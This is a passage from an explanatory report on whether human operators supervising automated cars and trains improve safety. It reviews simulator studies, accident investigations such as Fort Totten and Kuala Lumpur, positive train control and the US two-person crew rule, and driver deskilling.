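Comparing Waymo's driverless crash rate with its earlier rate under supervision wouldn't isolate the operator's effect either. Waymo removed operators when and where it judged the software ready, so the driverless miles come from better software and from places the company chose. The 2020 paper covers both kinds of operation in the same area, but the miles with operators are all from 2019, while the driverless miles run to September 2020. There was also only one contact in 65,000 driverless miles, so the true driverless rate could be much lower or far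 higher than the rate with operators.

Differences between companies can also hide the operator's effect on safety. Chen and Shladover found that on San Francisco's city streets, supervised automated cars from several companies crashed about as often per mile as Uber's human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than the Uber drivers, while Cruise's crashed more often. Removing the operator could therefore appear to make a car safer or more dangerous, depending on which company's driverless cars were studied. Chen and Shladover considered the samples too small to determine whether the automation was safer than human drivers.

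A company could measure a safety operator's effect by running the same software on the same streets and randomly choosing which cars carry an operator. Waymo and Tesla both have cars that can drive with or without one, but Waymo's cars now have so few serious crashes that a trial with them would need hundreds of millions of miles, half of them with a paid operator in the car.

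## Do train drivers notice faults and obstacles when a system drives the train?

Researchers have studied train drivers far less than car drivers. In 2005, Marinakos and colleagues published a US simulator study that is one of the few experiments to compare manual and automatic train driving directly. Twelve people, mostly students, each made three 45-minute round trips in a simulated high-speed train. On one trip they controlled the speed themselves. On another, partial automation held the speed they set, but they did the braking. On the third, full automation followed the signals and speed limits, much like a GoA2 system.

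On every trip, the participants watched for two kinds of equipment fault. A motor could stop drawing current, which showed on a gauge for 12 seconds, or a wheel bearing could heat up unusually fast for 20 seconds. They also had to stop if a car got stuck on a level crossing, where a road crosses the track. None of the faults affected the automation, so the experiment doesn't show how well people notice failures of the system driving the train.

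| | Manual | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment faults caught, out of 27 | 21 | 18 | 22 |
| False alarms | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Average distance left after stopping for a blocked crossing | 128 m | 85 m | 77 m |
| Collisions at blocked crossings | 0 of 11 | 2 of 12 | 1 of 11 |
| Average error when asked the train's speed | 5.7 mph | 4.0 mph | 7.7 mph |

The average distances come from the individual trials in the report's appendix and leave out the collisions.

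The differences in faults caught were not statistically significant. With only 27 faults in each mode, one person's bad trip could change how the modes rank. The differences at blocked crossings are more convincing. Ten people met a blocked crossing under both manual control and full automation. Nine stopped farther from the car under manual control, and the tenth hit the car only under full automation. At the crossings' speed limit of 62 mph (100 km/h), the extra 51 meters of margin under manual control corresponds to braking about 1.8 seconds sooner.

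There are two reasons for caution about this result. The researchers' tests reach the usual threshold for significance only if they are one-sided, meaning that they check for a difference in only one direction. The blocked crossings were also in different places under manual and automatic driving. Eight of the 11 under manual control were at crossings numbered 1 or 4, compared with two of the 23 under automation. If the numbers follow the report's list of positions, crossing 1 was less than a mile from the start, where the train may still have been gathering speed. At the four crossings where manual and automatic driving can be compared, people left more room on average under manual control at three and about the same at the fourth, but each comparison involves only a handful of trials.

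### Why automation could help with gauges and hurt at crossings

Under full automation, people didn't have to keep checking the speedometer, so they had more time for the other instruments. They were better at recalling the bearing temperature and the train's position when the researchers paused the simulation and blanked the screens. One participant said they could check all the information systematically. Checking this way would help in catching equipment faults.

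To stop the train at a blocked crossing, participants needed the information they had been ignoring. Marinakos and colleagues think people saw the obstruction at least as early as in manual driving, but then had to check their speed before deciding how hard to brake. Similarly, in Lee and colleagues' driving simulator, people looked at hazards just as early when supervising as when driving, but acted later.

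Not knowing the speed can't be the whole explanation, though, because people under partial automation knew their speed best and still left less room at blocked crossings than manual drivers did. They probably knew it best because the controls for setting it were awkward and they kept checking whether the train had responded. One participant said another reason for leaving less room was having to grab the controls after taking both hands off them to concentrate on other things.

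Most participants (83 percent) said full automation gave them the lowest workload, but 75 percent also found it the most stressful. Two-thirds preferred to drive manually.

### Fewer false alarms as the trip went on

Participants became less willing to report faults over the trip, and they caught three fewer in the last 15 minutes than in the first 15. The number caught fell by two under manual driving, by one under full automation and not at all under partial automation, so the decline was no worse under automation.

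The researchers' measure of bias, which runs from −1 to 1, rose from about 0 to 1 in the last 15 minutes. The measure equals 1 whenever there are no false alarms, no matter how many faults people catch, so the jump reflects only a drop from six false alarms in the middle of the trip to none at the end. If each of the 11 false alarms had been equally likely to happen at any time, the chance of none falling in the last third would be about 1 percent, so the change is probably real. Marinakos and colleagues suggest that people had adjusted to how rare faults were.

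The study grew out of earlier work by Edward Lanzilotta at MIT. *Human factors phase III* (Lanzilotta and Sheridan, 2005) also compared manual driving with partial and full automation. In Lanzilotta's 1995 thesis, each trip had six faults instead of two, and people again caught the most under full automation and the fewest under partial automation. However, they rated their own awareness of the situation lowest under full automation. In the later experiment, people answered questions about most of the instruments most accurately under full automation, and only their knowledge of speed was worst. Losing track of one important quantity may therefore make people feel out of touch in general.

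### Professional drivers

Students with three hours' training may not behave like professional train drivers. Brandenburger and Jipp (2017), in *Effects of Expertise for Automatic Train Operations*, tested 26 train drivers in a realistic simulator with manual and automatic speed control, and measured how quickly they reacted to critical events outside normal running. The drivers reacted more slowly with automatic speed control, as research in other fields had suggested they would. This agrees with the late braking in the American experiment.

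Fatigue is one possible cause. *Countering train driver fatigue in automatic train operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) reports that fatigue increased significantly among 26 drivers during a two-hour simulator study with manual and automated driving. But drivers also tire when driving manually, particularly on long, uniform routes such as those of freight trains, so an increase over two hours alone isn't evidence against automation.

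*Task-induced fatigue when implementing high grades of railway automation* (Brandenburger, Naumann and Jipp, 2019) compared several grades of automation. At the highest grades, drivers became remote operators who monitored trains from a control center and drove them only when the system signaled for help during a disruption. Across this line of research, intermediate grades combined with monotonous work made drivers more tired and worse at dealing with failures, whereas remote work was less monotonous and had the opposite effect. Brandenburger therefore proposes in *On Track* that railways move toward driverless trains with staff who diagnose faults and recover trains remotely. More automation could make the remaining human job easier to do well, but remote staff can't act on something the train doesn't report, such as a coat caught in a door.

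In a more recent experiment, reported in *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues had 14 professional drivers supervise a simulated GoA2 train during three automated drives. The drivers only had to sound the horn at objects on the track and respond to reminders from the dead man's handle, a device that checks whether the driver is still conscious. During the second drive, they also did a demanding 55-minute memory task meant to tire them mentally. They reacted more slowly to objects and missed more reminders in the third drive than in the first, but neither difference was significant. The only significant change was in heart rate variability. This result is hard to interpret because the researchers predicted that variability would rise with fatigue and reported that it fell, yet described all the changes as going in the expected direction.

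The experiment was designed to find out which sensors can detect a tired driver. It can't show whether supervising a train makes drivers tired, because the memory task tired them and nobody drove manually for comparison. With 14 drivers, the researchers could also easily have missed a real slowing of reactions.

### Watching an open line in Japan

GoA2 trains in Japan usually run on lines with almost no obstacles, such as subways. The government has also considered a grade it calls GoA2.5 for rural lines that have level crossings and no complete barrier along the track. A system would drive the train, and a person in the front cab would watch the line and stop the train in an emergency. That person might not have a train driver's license. Japan is interested because its population is shrinking and railways have trouble recruiting drivers.

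In *Identifying the characteristics of driving a GoA2.5 train*, Akatsuka (2022) took an existing list of 37 tasks in running a train and found that the system would take over 15 of them. All 15 are things a driver actively does, such as working out how to make up lost time or braking for a curve. Automating them would remove some common errors, including missing a station stop or exceeding a temporary speed limit. The person in the cab would mostly keep watch and, at stations, press the start button after a safety check.

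Akatsuka distinguishes two ways of watching. In the first, a person waits for something abnormal to appear and responds quickly. This is closer to the task in Mackworth's clock experiment. In the second, a person looks for things that might become dangerous, such as someone standing near the track or a car approaching a crossing, and predicts what they will do. Someone who does this well can be ready before a car drives onto the track. Akatsuka argues that GoA2.5 needs the second kind, although both require sustained attention, which people find difficult.

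Akatsuka argues that people who no longer plan and control the train's movement get too little mental stimulation, so the work becomes monotonous, their brains become less active, and they overlook the people and cars they should be watching. Some crossings on such lines have no barriers, and some have no alarms either. Akatsuka did not test this chain of causes. The paper combines earlier research with ten draft questions about monotony for a future staff survey.

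If Akatsuka is right, a bored operator on these rural lines is a greater risk than an equally bored subway operator. The rural operator would have more hazards to spot, and would have less automatic protection because the lines lack automatic train control, which normally backs up the automatic driving.

### How well drivers see obstacles when they are driving

To judge how much worse drivers detect obstacles when they supervise a system, we need to know how well they detect them when driving manually. Regulators also need this information because European rules let a company justify a new system by showing that it is as safe as an existing one with similar functions, and the existing "system" can be a human driver. Justifying an obstacle-detecting camera this way requires measuring how well drivers detect obstacles.

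*Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) reports 711 such measurements from two German simulators. The 43 professional drivers, 25 at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and 18 in Berlin, drove manually and sounded the horn whenever they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes appeared 800 meters ahead on straight track. They were 90 or 180 centimeters wide, and either bright orange, like a railway safety jacket, or a duller brown.

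The drives also varied in speed and train protection. At 40 km/h, drivers sometimes had no train protection and drove by sight, as at GoA0. On other drives they had PZB, a German system that checks the train at certain points along the track, or the European Train Control System (ETCS), which shows the speed limit and how far the train may go on a display in the cab.

Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, analyzed 690 reactions from the same experiments. Apparent size had the largest effect, with drivers taking about four times as long to react to the cubes that looked smallest as to those that looked largest. They were 25 percent slower to react to cubes in the dull color. They also took more than twice as long to react at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h, and were 29 percent faster at 160 km/h than at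 100 km/h.

Much of the difference in reaction time between slow and fast trains probably comes from how soon the cube grew large enough to notice, rather than from how alert the drivers were. A cube 800 meters away is hard to see, and a fast train gets closer to it sooner. For small, dull cubes, typical reaction times ranged from 2.3 seconds at 160 km/h to 15.7 seconds at 40 km/h. The distance remaining when the driver reacted, calculated from each reaction time and speed, varied much less, from about 580 to 700 meters. The slow reactions would also be harmless, since a train at 40 km/h can easily stop in 600 meters.

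The two simulators showed the cubes at different sizes. A real 90-centimeter cube 800 meters away covers a visual angle of about 3.9 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). The small cube in Berlin covered 3.8 arcminutes when it appeared, but the one at DLR covered 6.7, so it looked about 460 meters away. The reaction times from DLR are therefore probably too short to use as a standard for real cameras.

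Drivers reacted 47 percent faster when driving by sight than with PZB, perhaps because having no instruments to consult left them more time to watch the track. Most of this difference came from DLR, however. In Berlin, drivers were only slightly faster by sight in three of the four comparisons, and they were slower in the fourth, which used small, dull cubes. Everyone also did the drive by sight last, after about an hour of practice at spotting cubes. Drivers did not react significantly more slowly with ETCS than with PZB, even though ETCS gives them more to look at inside the cab.

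Drivers missed at most 45 of the 756 cubes in the planned drives (6 percent). The published measurements don't show the exact number, and technical problems account for some of the 45. This is a low miss rate, but the drivers knew what to look for, met a cube every few minutes and didn't have to make decisions about braking. Cogan and colleagues note that the drives were short and that drivers might react more slowly during a seven-hour shift.

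### When even a perfect driver cannot stop

Drivers have to be much closer to see real objects than to see these cubes. The next table uses measurements that Tagiew and Balaji collected from German field trials and, for the rock, from Japanese accident statistics. The speeds are calculated for a train that starts braking at 1 m/s² the instant the driver sees the object, with no allowance for reaction time.

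| Object | Typical distance at which drivers see it | Highest speed at which the train can stop in time | Impact speed from 100 km/h | Impact speed from 160 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | 102 km/h | Stops in time | 123 km/h |
| Car, by day | 300 m | 88 km/h | 47 km/h | 134 km/h |
| Person, by day | 240 m | 79 km/h | 61 km/h | 139 km/h |
| Person or car, at night | Under 60 m | 39 km/h | 92 km/h | 155 km/h |
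| Fallen rock | 30 m | 28 km/h | 96 km/h | 158 km/h |

Suppose a person is standing on the track by day while a train approaches at 100 km/h, and the driver sees them from 240 meters away. Braking at 1 m/s², the train needs 386 meters to stop, so even if the driver reacts instantly, it is still moving at 61 km/h when it reaches the person. A driver who reacts instantly could stop in time only if the train were traveling below 79 km/h. If the driver takes two seconds to react, that limit falls to 72 km/h. With better brakes that slow the train at 1.3 m/s², a driver who reacts instantly could stop from 90 km/h.

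At 160 km/h, the train needs 988 meters to stop. Even if a driver in the German simulators had braked the moment a cube appeared, the train would still have been traveling at 70 km/h after 800 meters.

The figure for rocks is probably too pessimistic, because accident statistics leave out the rocks that drivers saw early enough to avoid. The other figures may be too optimistic, because they come from experiments in which people expect to see something. Curves, hills and trees can also hide an object until the train is much closer.

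Accident data are consistent with this. Tagiew and Balaji cite an analysis of two years of accidents in an undisclosed part of Europe, which estimated that drivers can avoid about 28 percent of collisions with obstacles in good visibility (95 percent confidence interval 16 to 40 percent) and 12 percent across all conditions. In the formula for the supervised crash rate, *m* for obstacles on the track would be about 0.88, mostly because of the train's braking distance rather than driver inattention.

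This limits how much safety a railway could lose through inattentive supervision. If a GoA2 driver noticed obstacles in time half as often as a manual driver, the share of collisions prevented would fall from 12 to 6 percent, and collisions would rise by about 7 percent. The loss could be greater on slow lines, where a manual driver can often stop in time. Drivers can also reduce the harm from collisions they can't prevent. Braking from 100 to 61 km/h removes more than 60 percent of the train's energy, and sounding the horn may make someone leave the track.

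A fast driverless train can't stop in time either if its camera detects obstacles no farther away than a person could, however reliable the camera is. To do better than a perfect driver, a railway needs sensors with a longer range, warnings from equipment beside the track, or fences that keep people and cars off the track.

### What the Europe's Rail assessment measured

Dressler and colleagues' 2026 assessment for the European rail research program covers GoA2 on main lines and includes a list of risks and a simulation.

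The list mentioned earlier contains predictions about how GoA2 would change the work of train crews on Sweden's Iron Ore Line. Besides the risks already described, it includes underload, meaning drivers have too little to do, and "mode confusion", in which drivers don't know whether they or the system are in control. These predictions are reasonable, but nobody observed Swedish drivers supervising a GoA2 train.

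The simulation took place in the Netherlands and involved seven train drivers, 13 traffic controllers and six network controllers, who reroute and cancel trains. Each team handled train delays and a larger disruption, first with today's trains and later with every train under GoA2. Participants rated their workload on a seven-point scale.

| Average workload | Delays, today's trains | Delays, GoA2 | Disruption, today's trains | Disruption, GoA2 |
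|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train drivers | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

The drivers' workload hardly changed, so these ratings don't confirm the predicted underload. They are weak evidence either way, because only three drivers rated the delays under GoA2. The controllers' workload increased, even though participants said that having already seen the same delays and disruption made the GoA2 sessions easier. The increase was mainly due to a mismatch with Dutch procedures. Traffic controllers normally deal with a delay locally without changing the planned times, but the automatic trains followed the planned times, so network controllers had to change the plan.

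The simulation can't show whether drivers notice faults or obstacles. The technology didn't allow the researchers to simulate an accident or similar emergency, and technical problems kept them from analyzing anyone's performance. Average trust in automation fell from 3.5 to 3.2 out of 5 during the day across all participants, but only from 3.5 to 3.4 among the drivers. The drivers were test drivers with previous experience of GoA2, and they spent only about an hour with it in the simulation.

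In the discussion afterwards, drivers named reduced attention and boredom as risks. Like the Swedish list, these were expectations, though they were informed by some experience with such trains. Some drivers also asked for a display showing when the system was going to start braking, because they would still be responsible if it made a mistake. Drivers on the Volvo test track also lacked this information, and waited for a car to brake without being able to tell that it wouldn't. Train drivers need it even more, because by the time a train has obviously failed to brake, it may not have enough track left to stop.

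## What does the accident record of automated railways show?

Washington's Metrorail opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves. It went back to manual driving in 2009, after a collision killed nine people, and has since returned to automatic operation. An operator sat in the cab throughout, and automatic train protection was supposed to keep trains apart in both modes, so Metrorail's history is directly relevant to how automatic driving itself affects safety.

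### A train the system failed to detect

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro Red Line train in automatic mode hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. The collision killed the moving train's operator and others. NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the collision to the equipment that detects where trains are.

Metrorail's track consists of sections called track circuits. A transmitter at one end of a section sends an electrical signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, the control system treats the section as vacant. A train's wheels and axles divert the signal, so the receiver gets nothing and the system treats the section as occupied. This is meant to be fail-safe, because a dead transmitter or a broken wire also makes the system treat the section as occupied.

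Track circuit B2-304 failed dangerously, showing its section of track as vacant when a train was standing there. Its electronics produced a stray signal that resembled the real one and reached the receiver through the metal equipment rack instead of the rails. The circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days.

A train that the system fails to detect gets no speed command, which makes it stop. Most of the earlier trains presumably had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the system detected them again. But on June 22, train 214 entered the faulty section at only about 25 mph. Its operator was driving manually, against the rules, and had been slowing for another train ahead. Train 214 stopped entirely inside the faulty section, and the system then treated the line as clear for train 112 behind it.

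| Time | Train 112 |
|---|---|
| 4:56:41 | Speed command drops from 55 mph to 0 because of train 214 ahead |
| About 4:57:03 | Comes to a stop |
| 4:57:20 | Speed command returns to 55 mph, and the train accelerates |
| About 4:58 | Hits train 214 at roughly 49 mph |

During the brief stop, the operator of train 112 told her passengers that another train was ahead. She couldn't have seen it from there, so she probably inferred it from the stop. When her train set off again, she had good reason to think the other train had moved on.

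### Seven seconds

The NTSB repeated the approach with similar trains. The operator would have had a partial view of train 214 from about 1,180 feet (360 meters) away, and a full view, including both red marker lights, from 470 feet. Investigators found her emergency brake button pressed. If she had pressed it as soon as train 214 was fully visible, her train would still have hit train 214 at about 24 mph. If she had pressed it three seconds later, the impact would have been at about 44 mph. The NTSB concluded that there was not enough time to stop once the train was in full view.

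The partial view gave her more time. NTSB's figures imply that her train needed about 580 feet to stop from 55 mph. If it was already going that fast when train 214 first came into sight, she had 600 feet, or about seven seconds, to start braking. In that time she had to work out that the train ahead was stationary and that her own train was not going to stop for it. Trains ran close together at rush hour, and the system had probably stopped her train behind others many times. As on the Volvo test track, a vehicle about to brake would at first have behaved the same as one that had detected nothing.

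With the same faulty track circuit, a manual driver of train 112 would also have had permission to go 55 mph, but could have chosen to go slower. The operator of train 214 was going 25 mph where the system allowed 45, because he expected to have to stop. Someone driving train 112 with the same caution might have had time to brake. This is the best argument from Fort Totten that a person driving is a more independent check than a person watching, but it is weak because the operator's slow approach also left train 214 undetected in the faulty section. The NTSB notes that an automatic train could have entered just as slowly in heavy traffic.

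Controllers were also watching from Metrorail's control center. Each week they received about 3,000 alarms for track circuits that seemed to have lost a train and about 5,000 for circuits that seemed occupied when they were empty. The alarms averaged nearly 50 an hour, and the display returned to normal without anyone having to acknowledge them. According to the NTSB, nobody could have expected the controllers to realize that a collision was coming.

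Maintenance staff had a much better chance than the train operator of preventing the Fort Totten collision. After two near-collisions with a similar cause in 2005, Metrorail's engineers developed a test that would have exposed the faulty circuit. The test was due days before the collision and didn't depend on anyone's reaction time, but none of the technicians whom NTSB interviewed knew about it.

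### Automatic driving returns to Washington

Metrorail restored automatic operation on the Red Line in December 2024 and on the Green and Yellow Lines in May 2025. Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025) reports that the remaining lines followed on June 15, 2025. Metrorail made the change partly to stop trains from passing red signals, which can lead to a collision.

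WMATA's *ATO Update* (2025), a presentation by the agency that runs Metrorail, reports no red signal overruns on the automated Red Line between mid-December and early June, and three on the lines that people were still driving. The difference is encouraging, but it rests on very few events. If the Red Line provides about a quarter of the service and had overruns at the same rate as the other lines, it would be expected to have one, and there would be a 37 percent chance of it having none.

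Systemwide totals of red signal overruns don't yet show a clear improvement. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W 0430 Red Signal Overrun at Brentwood Rail Yard* (2026) gives 14 overruns in 2024, 11 in 2025 and 9 in the first five months of 2026. The recent increase may be chance, because at the 2024 rate, nine or more overruns in five months would happen about one time in seven.

The totals also don't show that automatic driving has failed, because people still drive the trains some of the time. Seven of the overruns in 2025 and three of those in 2026 happened in rail yards, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *W 0429 Red Signal Overrun Dulles Rail Yard* (2026). People also take over the driving in bad weather, when trains in both directions share one track, and when workers are on the line (The GW Hatchet, 2025). If they made more mistakes, the total could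 rise even if no train passed a red signal while running automatically.

Automatic trains are worse at stopping in the right place. Washington Metrorail's Red Line had about 220 station overruns between December 2024 and April 2025, The GW Hatchet reports, compared with 144 on the entire system in all of 2023. By June 10 the Red Line's count had reached 273, and the Green and Yellow Lines had 25 in their first ten days of automatic operation, according to Trains' *DC Metrorail still seeking cause of automated operation overruns* (2025). The safety commission made further work on the problem a condition of expanding automatic operation. Metrorail tried to reduce overruns at Arlington Cemetery by lowering the speed at which trains approach a platform, according to the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Arlington Cemetery Train Approach Speed Adjustment* (2025).

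The operator of train 214 had refused to use automatic mode in 2009 because he doubted that it would stop properly at stations. He gave the NTSB no evidence for this, but the restored system has had that problem.

A station overrun is usually much less dangerous than passing a red signal, as long as nobody opens a door beyond the end of the platform. So automatic driving may make Metrorail safer even if it causes hundreds of station overruns for each red signal overrun it prevents. An attentive operator makes station overruns less dangerous by keeping the doors closed.

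### Metros with nobody in the cab

A lower accident rate on unattended (GoA4) metros would not show that drivers are unnecessary, because these lines often differ from lines with drivers in other ways. Many are relatively new, and they usually run in tunnels, on viaducts or behind fences. Many also have platform doors, which open only when a train is in the station and keep people from falling or climbing onto the track. The same doors and fences would also reduce accidents on a line with drivers. The fairest comparison would use a line that installed them first and removed its drivers later, but serious accidents would be so rare that the comparison could take decades to produce a result.

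Individual accidents at least show what a person on board might have caught. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) records an accident at Shin-Sugita, at the end of Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line, at about 8:15 p.m. on June 1, 2019. A driverless train set off in the wrong direction, ran backward for about 25 meters and hit the buffer at the end of the track. An early account by grape Japan reports that 14 people were injured and that a wire carrying the direction command had probably become disconnected.

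Three people were monitoring the line from its headquarters, but none noticed the train reversing until the collision triggered an emergency stop, according to SoraNews24 (2019). A person in the cab would probably have noticed at once. If the train accelerated and braked at about 1 m/s², it took around seven seconds to reach the buffer, and applying the emergency brake within five seconds would have prevented the collision.

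A human would easily catch this kind of failure, which the automation's designers had evidently not provided for. But a simple device that compares a train's actual direction with the commanded one, and brakes if they differ, would also catch it, without a person on every train. The company said this was the first accident of its kind since the line opened in 1989, so attendants would have had one such accident to prevent in 30 years.

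In Kuala Lumpur, people caused an accident while dealing with a faulty train. On May 24, 2021, an automatic train with 213 passengers collided head-on with an empty train on the Kelana Jaya line. The empty train had developed a fault, and an employee was driving it manually so that its onboard computer could be reset. The Phnom Penh Post reports that he drove it in the wrong direction, and that 47 people were seriously injured and 166 had minor injuries.

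The control center had held the passenger train at a station as a precaution. According to WapCar, it released that train before the empty one was safely back in automatic mode. Malaysia's transport minister, presenting the official investigation's findings, said the driver and the control center had both disregarded critical procedures (Malay Mail (2021)) and failed to communicate properly (MalaysiaNow (2021)).

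Automating a line therefore doesn't remove human error. People still step in when equipment fails, which is when the normal protection may be off and when they have had the least practice. In the formula for the supervised crash rate, the Kuala Lumpur collision counts toward *w*, the crashes that people cause by intervening, even though a machine fault made them intervene.

### When the machine backs up the driver

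With automatic train protection, a person drives the train and the machine catches the driver's errors. The US version, positive train control (PTC), is designed to prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering work zones, and trains running through switches left in the wrong position.

In 2015, an Amtrak train in Philadelphia entered a curve with a 50 mph limit at 106 mph and derailed, killing eight people. The driver was alone in the cab. A system that enforced the speed limit would have slowed the train whatever the driver was doing.

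The total number of accidents PTC has prevented is harder to estimate. The rate of US train accidents caused by human factors rose by more than 40 percent between 2013 and 2022, while railroads were installing PTC. That figure includes many kinds of error that PTC was never meant to catch, so it doesn't show that PTC failed. In FreightWaves' *AAR slams “hypocrisy” as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*, the railroads call 2025 their safest year by several measures, but the records they cite include accidents caused by track and equipment, which PTC doesn't prevent either. Neither trend yields an estimate like the 49 percent reduction in front-to-rear crashes for cars with automatic emergency braking.

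Automatic protection can also be missing or out of order when a driver needs it. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates US railroad safety, has cited outages, malfunctions and startup failures in PTC systems. NTSB has investigated a crash in the Philadelphia area in which a light rail car, on a line with automatic train control, hit the post at the end of its track with no recorded braking. At Fort Totten, the protection failed while drivers and controllers were relying on it.

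The main argument for automatic protection is therefore still that it leaves the tedious checking to the computer. The accidents described here are consistent with that argument, but they don't show how large the benefit is.

### One or two people on a freight train

American railroads and unions disagree about whether a freight train with positive train control also needs a second person on board. Most freight trains have an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who looks after the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) made two people the minimum, with exceptions for some smaller railroads. To run a train with one person, a large railroad must get the FRA to agree that this would be at least as safe.

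FRA had reached the opposite conclusion in 2019, when it withdrew an earlier proposal because its accident data didn't show that one-person crews were less safe. It has never claimed to have statistics that settle the question. *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2026) lists what FRA relied on instead: research on how engineers and conductors work together, freight trains now nearly three miles long, the rise in human-factor accidents, uncertainty about PTC, and first-hand accounts of accidents a second person had prevented.

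The best-known accident in the dispute over crew size is weak evidence that larger crews are safer. In 2013, a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and its cargo of crude oil exploded, killing 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that the use of a one-person crew contributed to the accident. Later that year, an oil train hit a derailed grain train at Casselton, North Dakota, and crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. The US Federal Railroad Administration first treated their response as a reason for larger crews, then argued in 2019 that one person with a good emergency plan could have done the same.

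The unions rely on their members' experience. FreightWaves' *Feds mandate 2-person minimum for most train crews* quotes a federation of transportation unions that calls two-person crews "inherently necessary". In the same article, the Association of American Railroads says the two-person rule has no proven connection to safety.

Neither side of the crew-size debate has accident data comparing one-person and two-person crews on similar trains. All the largest US railroads use two people, so their good safety record can't show that one would be enough. The rise in human-factor accidents can't show that a second person prevents them, since most of the trains involved presumably had one. Smaller railroads do run trains with one person, but a short, slow train on a branch line is a poor guide to a three-mile train on a main line. After the Amtrak derailment, NTSB asked FRA to record how many people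 were in the controlling cab in each accident, which would have begun to provide the missing data.

The appeals court upheld the rule two to one on August 11, 2026. The majority held that a safety regulator may act as a precaution before there are enough accidents to provide statistics. The dissenting judge objected that FRA had reversed itself on largely the same evidence and could not name one accident caused by having one person instead of two. The ruling settles what FRA may require but does not establish whether the second person makes trains safer.

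The railroads asked the full court to rehear the case in September (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). Congress may also write the requirement into law. A House committee voted 54 to 11 to add it to a transportation bill (The Spokesman-Review, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*), but the chair of a Senate committee was leaning against attaching it to any extension of the current law (Ogozalek and Marquette, 2026, *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language to any highway*).

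### What people do on an open line

Many of the examples that FRA collected involve jobs that begin after something has gone wrong. A conductor can set hand brakes, tell firefighters what a train is carrying, or separate the cars of a stopped train so that an ambulance can get through a level crossing. These jobs require little watching for rare errors, so the vigilance decrement hardly affects them. A railroad could send someone by road instead, but that takes time.

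Train crews also deal with trespassers. One former engineer told FRA about a small child on the track who didn't react to the train's horn or bell. The conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive and got the child's attention. No current protection system would have done that, but we can't tell from one rescue how often a second crew member makes such a difference.

At level crossings, waiting for a person to react can use up the little time available to brake. In September 2019, an express train in Yokohama hit a truck on a crossing, killing the truck's driver and injuring 77 people on the train. A flashing signal had warned the train driver to stop, but poles along the track partly blocked the view of it. Japan's safety board found that the driver had to apply the emergency brake within 1.8 seconds of the signal becoming recognizable, and called this difficult, according to Jiji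 Press' *非常ブレーキ「1.8秒以内」 現場前の信号、反応「困難」* (2021). The driver braked after about four seconds, and used the ordinary brake first. The railway's rules required drivers to stop promptly but did not specify which brake to use. If the warning had triggered the emergency brake automatically, braking would not have depended on the driver's reaction time.

Human operators have more to contribute once a train has stopped. After the collision at Fort Totten, the operator of train 214 walked back through the cars, moved passengers away from smoke and climbed down to the track. He reported the collision and asked the control center to cut the power because passengers were on the ground near the electrified rail. Then he went back in to help trapped people.

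Remote staff can lack information that someone at the scene could get by looking. About ten minutes after an earthquake derailed a driverless train in Japan in 2021, a dispatcher turned the power back on, intending to move the train to a station by remote control. Sparks flew and smoke came from under the floor. Someone standing beside the train could have told the dispatcher that it had derailed.

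## Does supervising automation erode the skill to take over?

The employee who drove the empty train in Kuala Lumpur was doing by hand what a computer normally did. Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that manual skills fade when people stop using them. People use the word "deskilling" for three problems. Experienced drivers may lose vehicle-handling skill over months or years of letting the system drive. New drivers may never acquire that skill. Any driver may also drive worse for a short time after taking over from the system. Refresher practice might help with the first problem, but a driver who has just taken over may only need a little more time.

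### Do experienced drivers forget how to drive?

Trösterer, Weingartner and colleagues (2016) studied this question in *You Never Forget How to Drive*, when few people had used automation for long. According to SECAN-Lab's outline, the project's questionnaire compares frequent drivers with people who once went a long time without driving, which gives researchers a way to study forgetting without automation. A later paper from the same team, *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018), reports that in an online study, how well people had originally learned to drive mattered more than how much skill they had since lost.

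People who had not driven for a while felt fairly secure about traffic rules but thought they had become worse at reacting to danger, according to *When the autopilot hands over to the human driver*, an article in the Austrian Science Fund's magazine, scilog. They felt uncomfortable overtaking a truck, for example. These self-assessments may not match how well they actually drive. The researchers also ran a more direct test, in which two groups practiced taking over from automation in a simulator, one group then stopped practicing, and both took a comparison test after six weeks. The researchers were still preparing the results for publication when the article appeared.

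California lets people renew an expired license without a driving test, however long ago it expired. *An Evaluation of the Effect of Gaps in Licensure on Traffic Safety* (Limrick, 2018) used crash records, which don't depend on drivers' opinions of their own driving, to compare drivers who had let their licenses lapse with drivers who had renewed early.

| License renewed | Drivers | License suspended or revoked in the two years before expiry | Crashes per 100 drivers, two years before expiry | Crashes per 100 drivers, two years after renewal |
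|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12,797 | 2% | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| 1 to 30 days late | 6,135 | 6% | 13.2 | 7.5 |
| 31 to 365 days late | 4,688 | 15% | 13.1 | 7.4 |
| More than a year late | 1,973 | 32% | 4.1 | 5.3 |

The drivers in the last row had gone an average of 3.6 years without a valid license. After adjusting for age, sex and earlier driving record, Limrick found no significant link between the length of the gap and later crashes.

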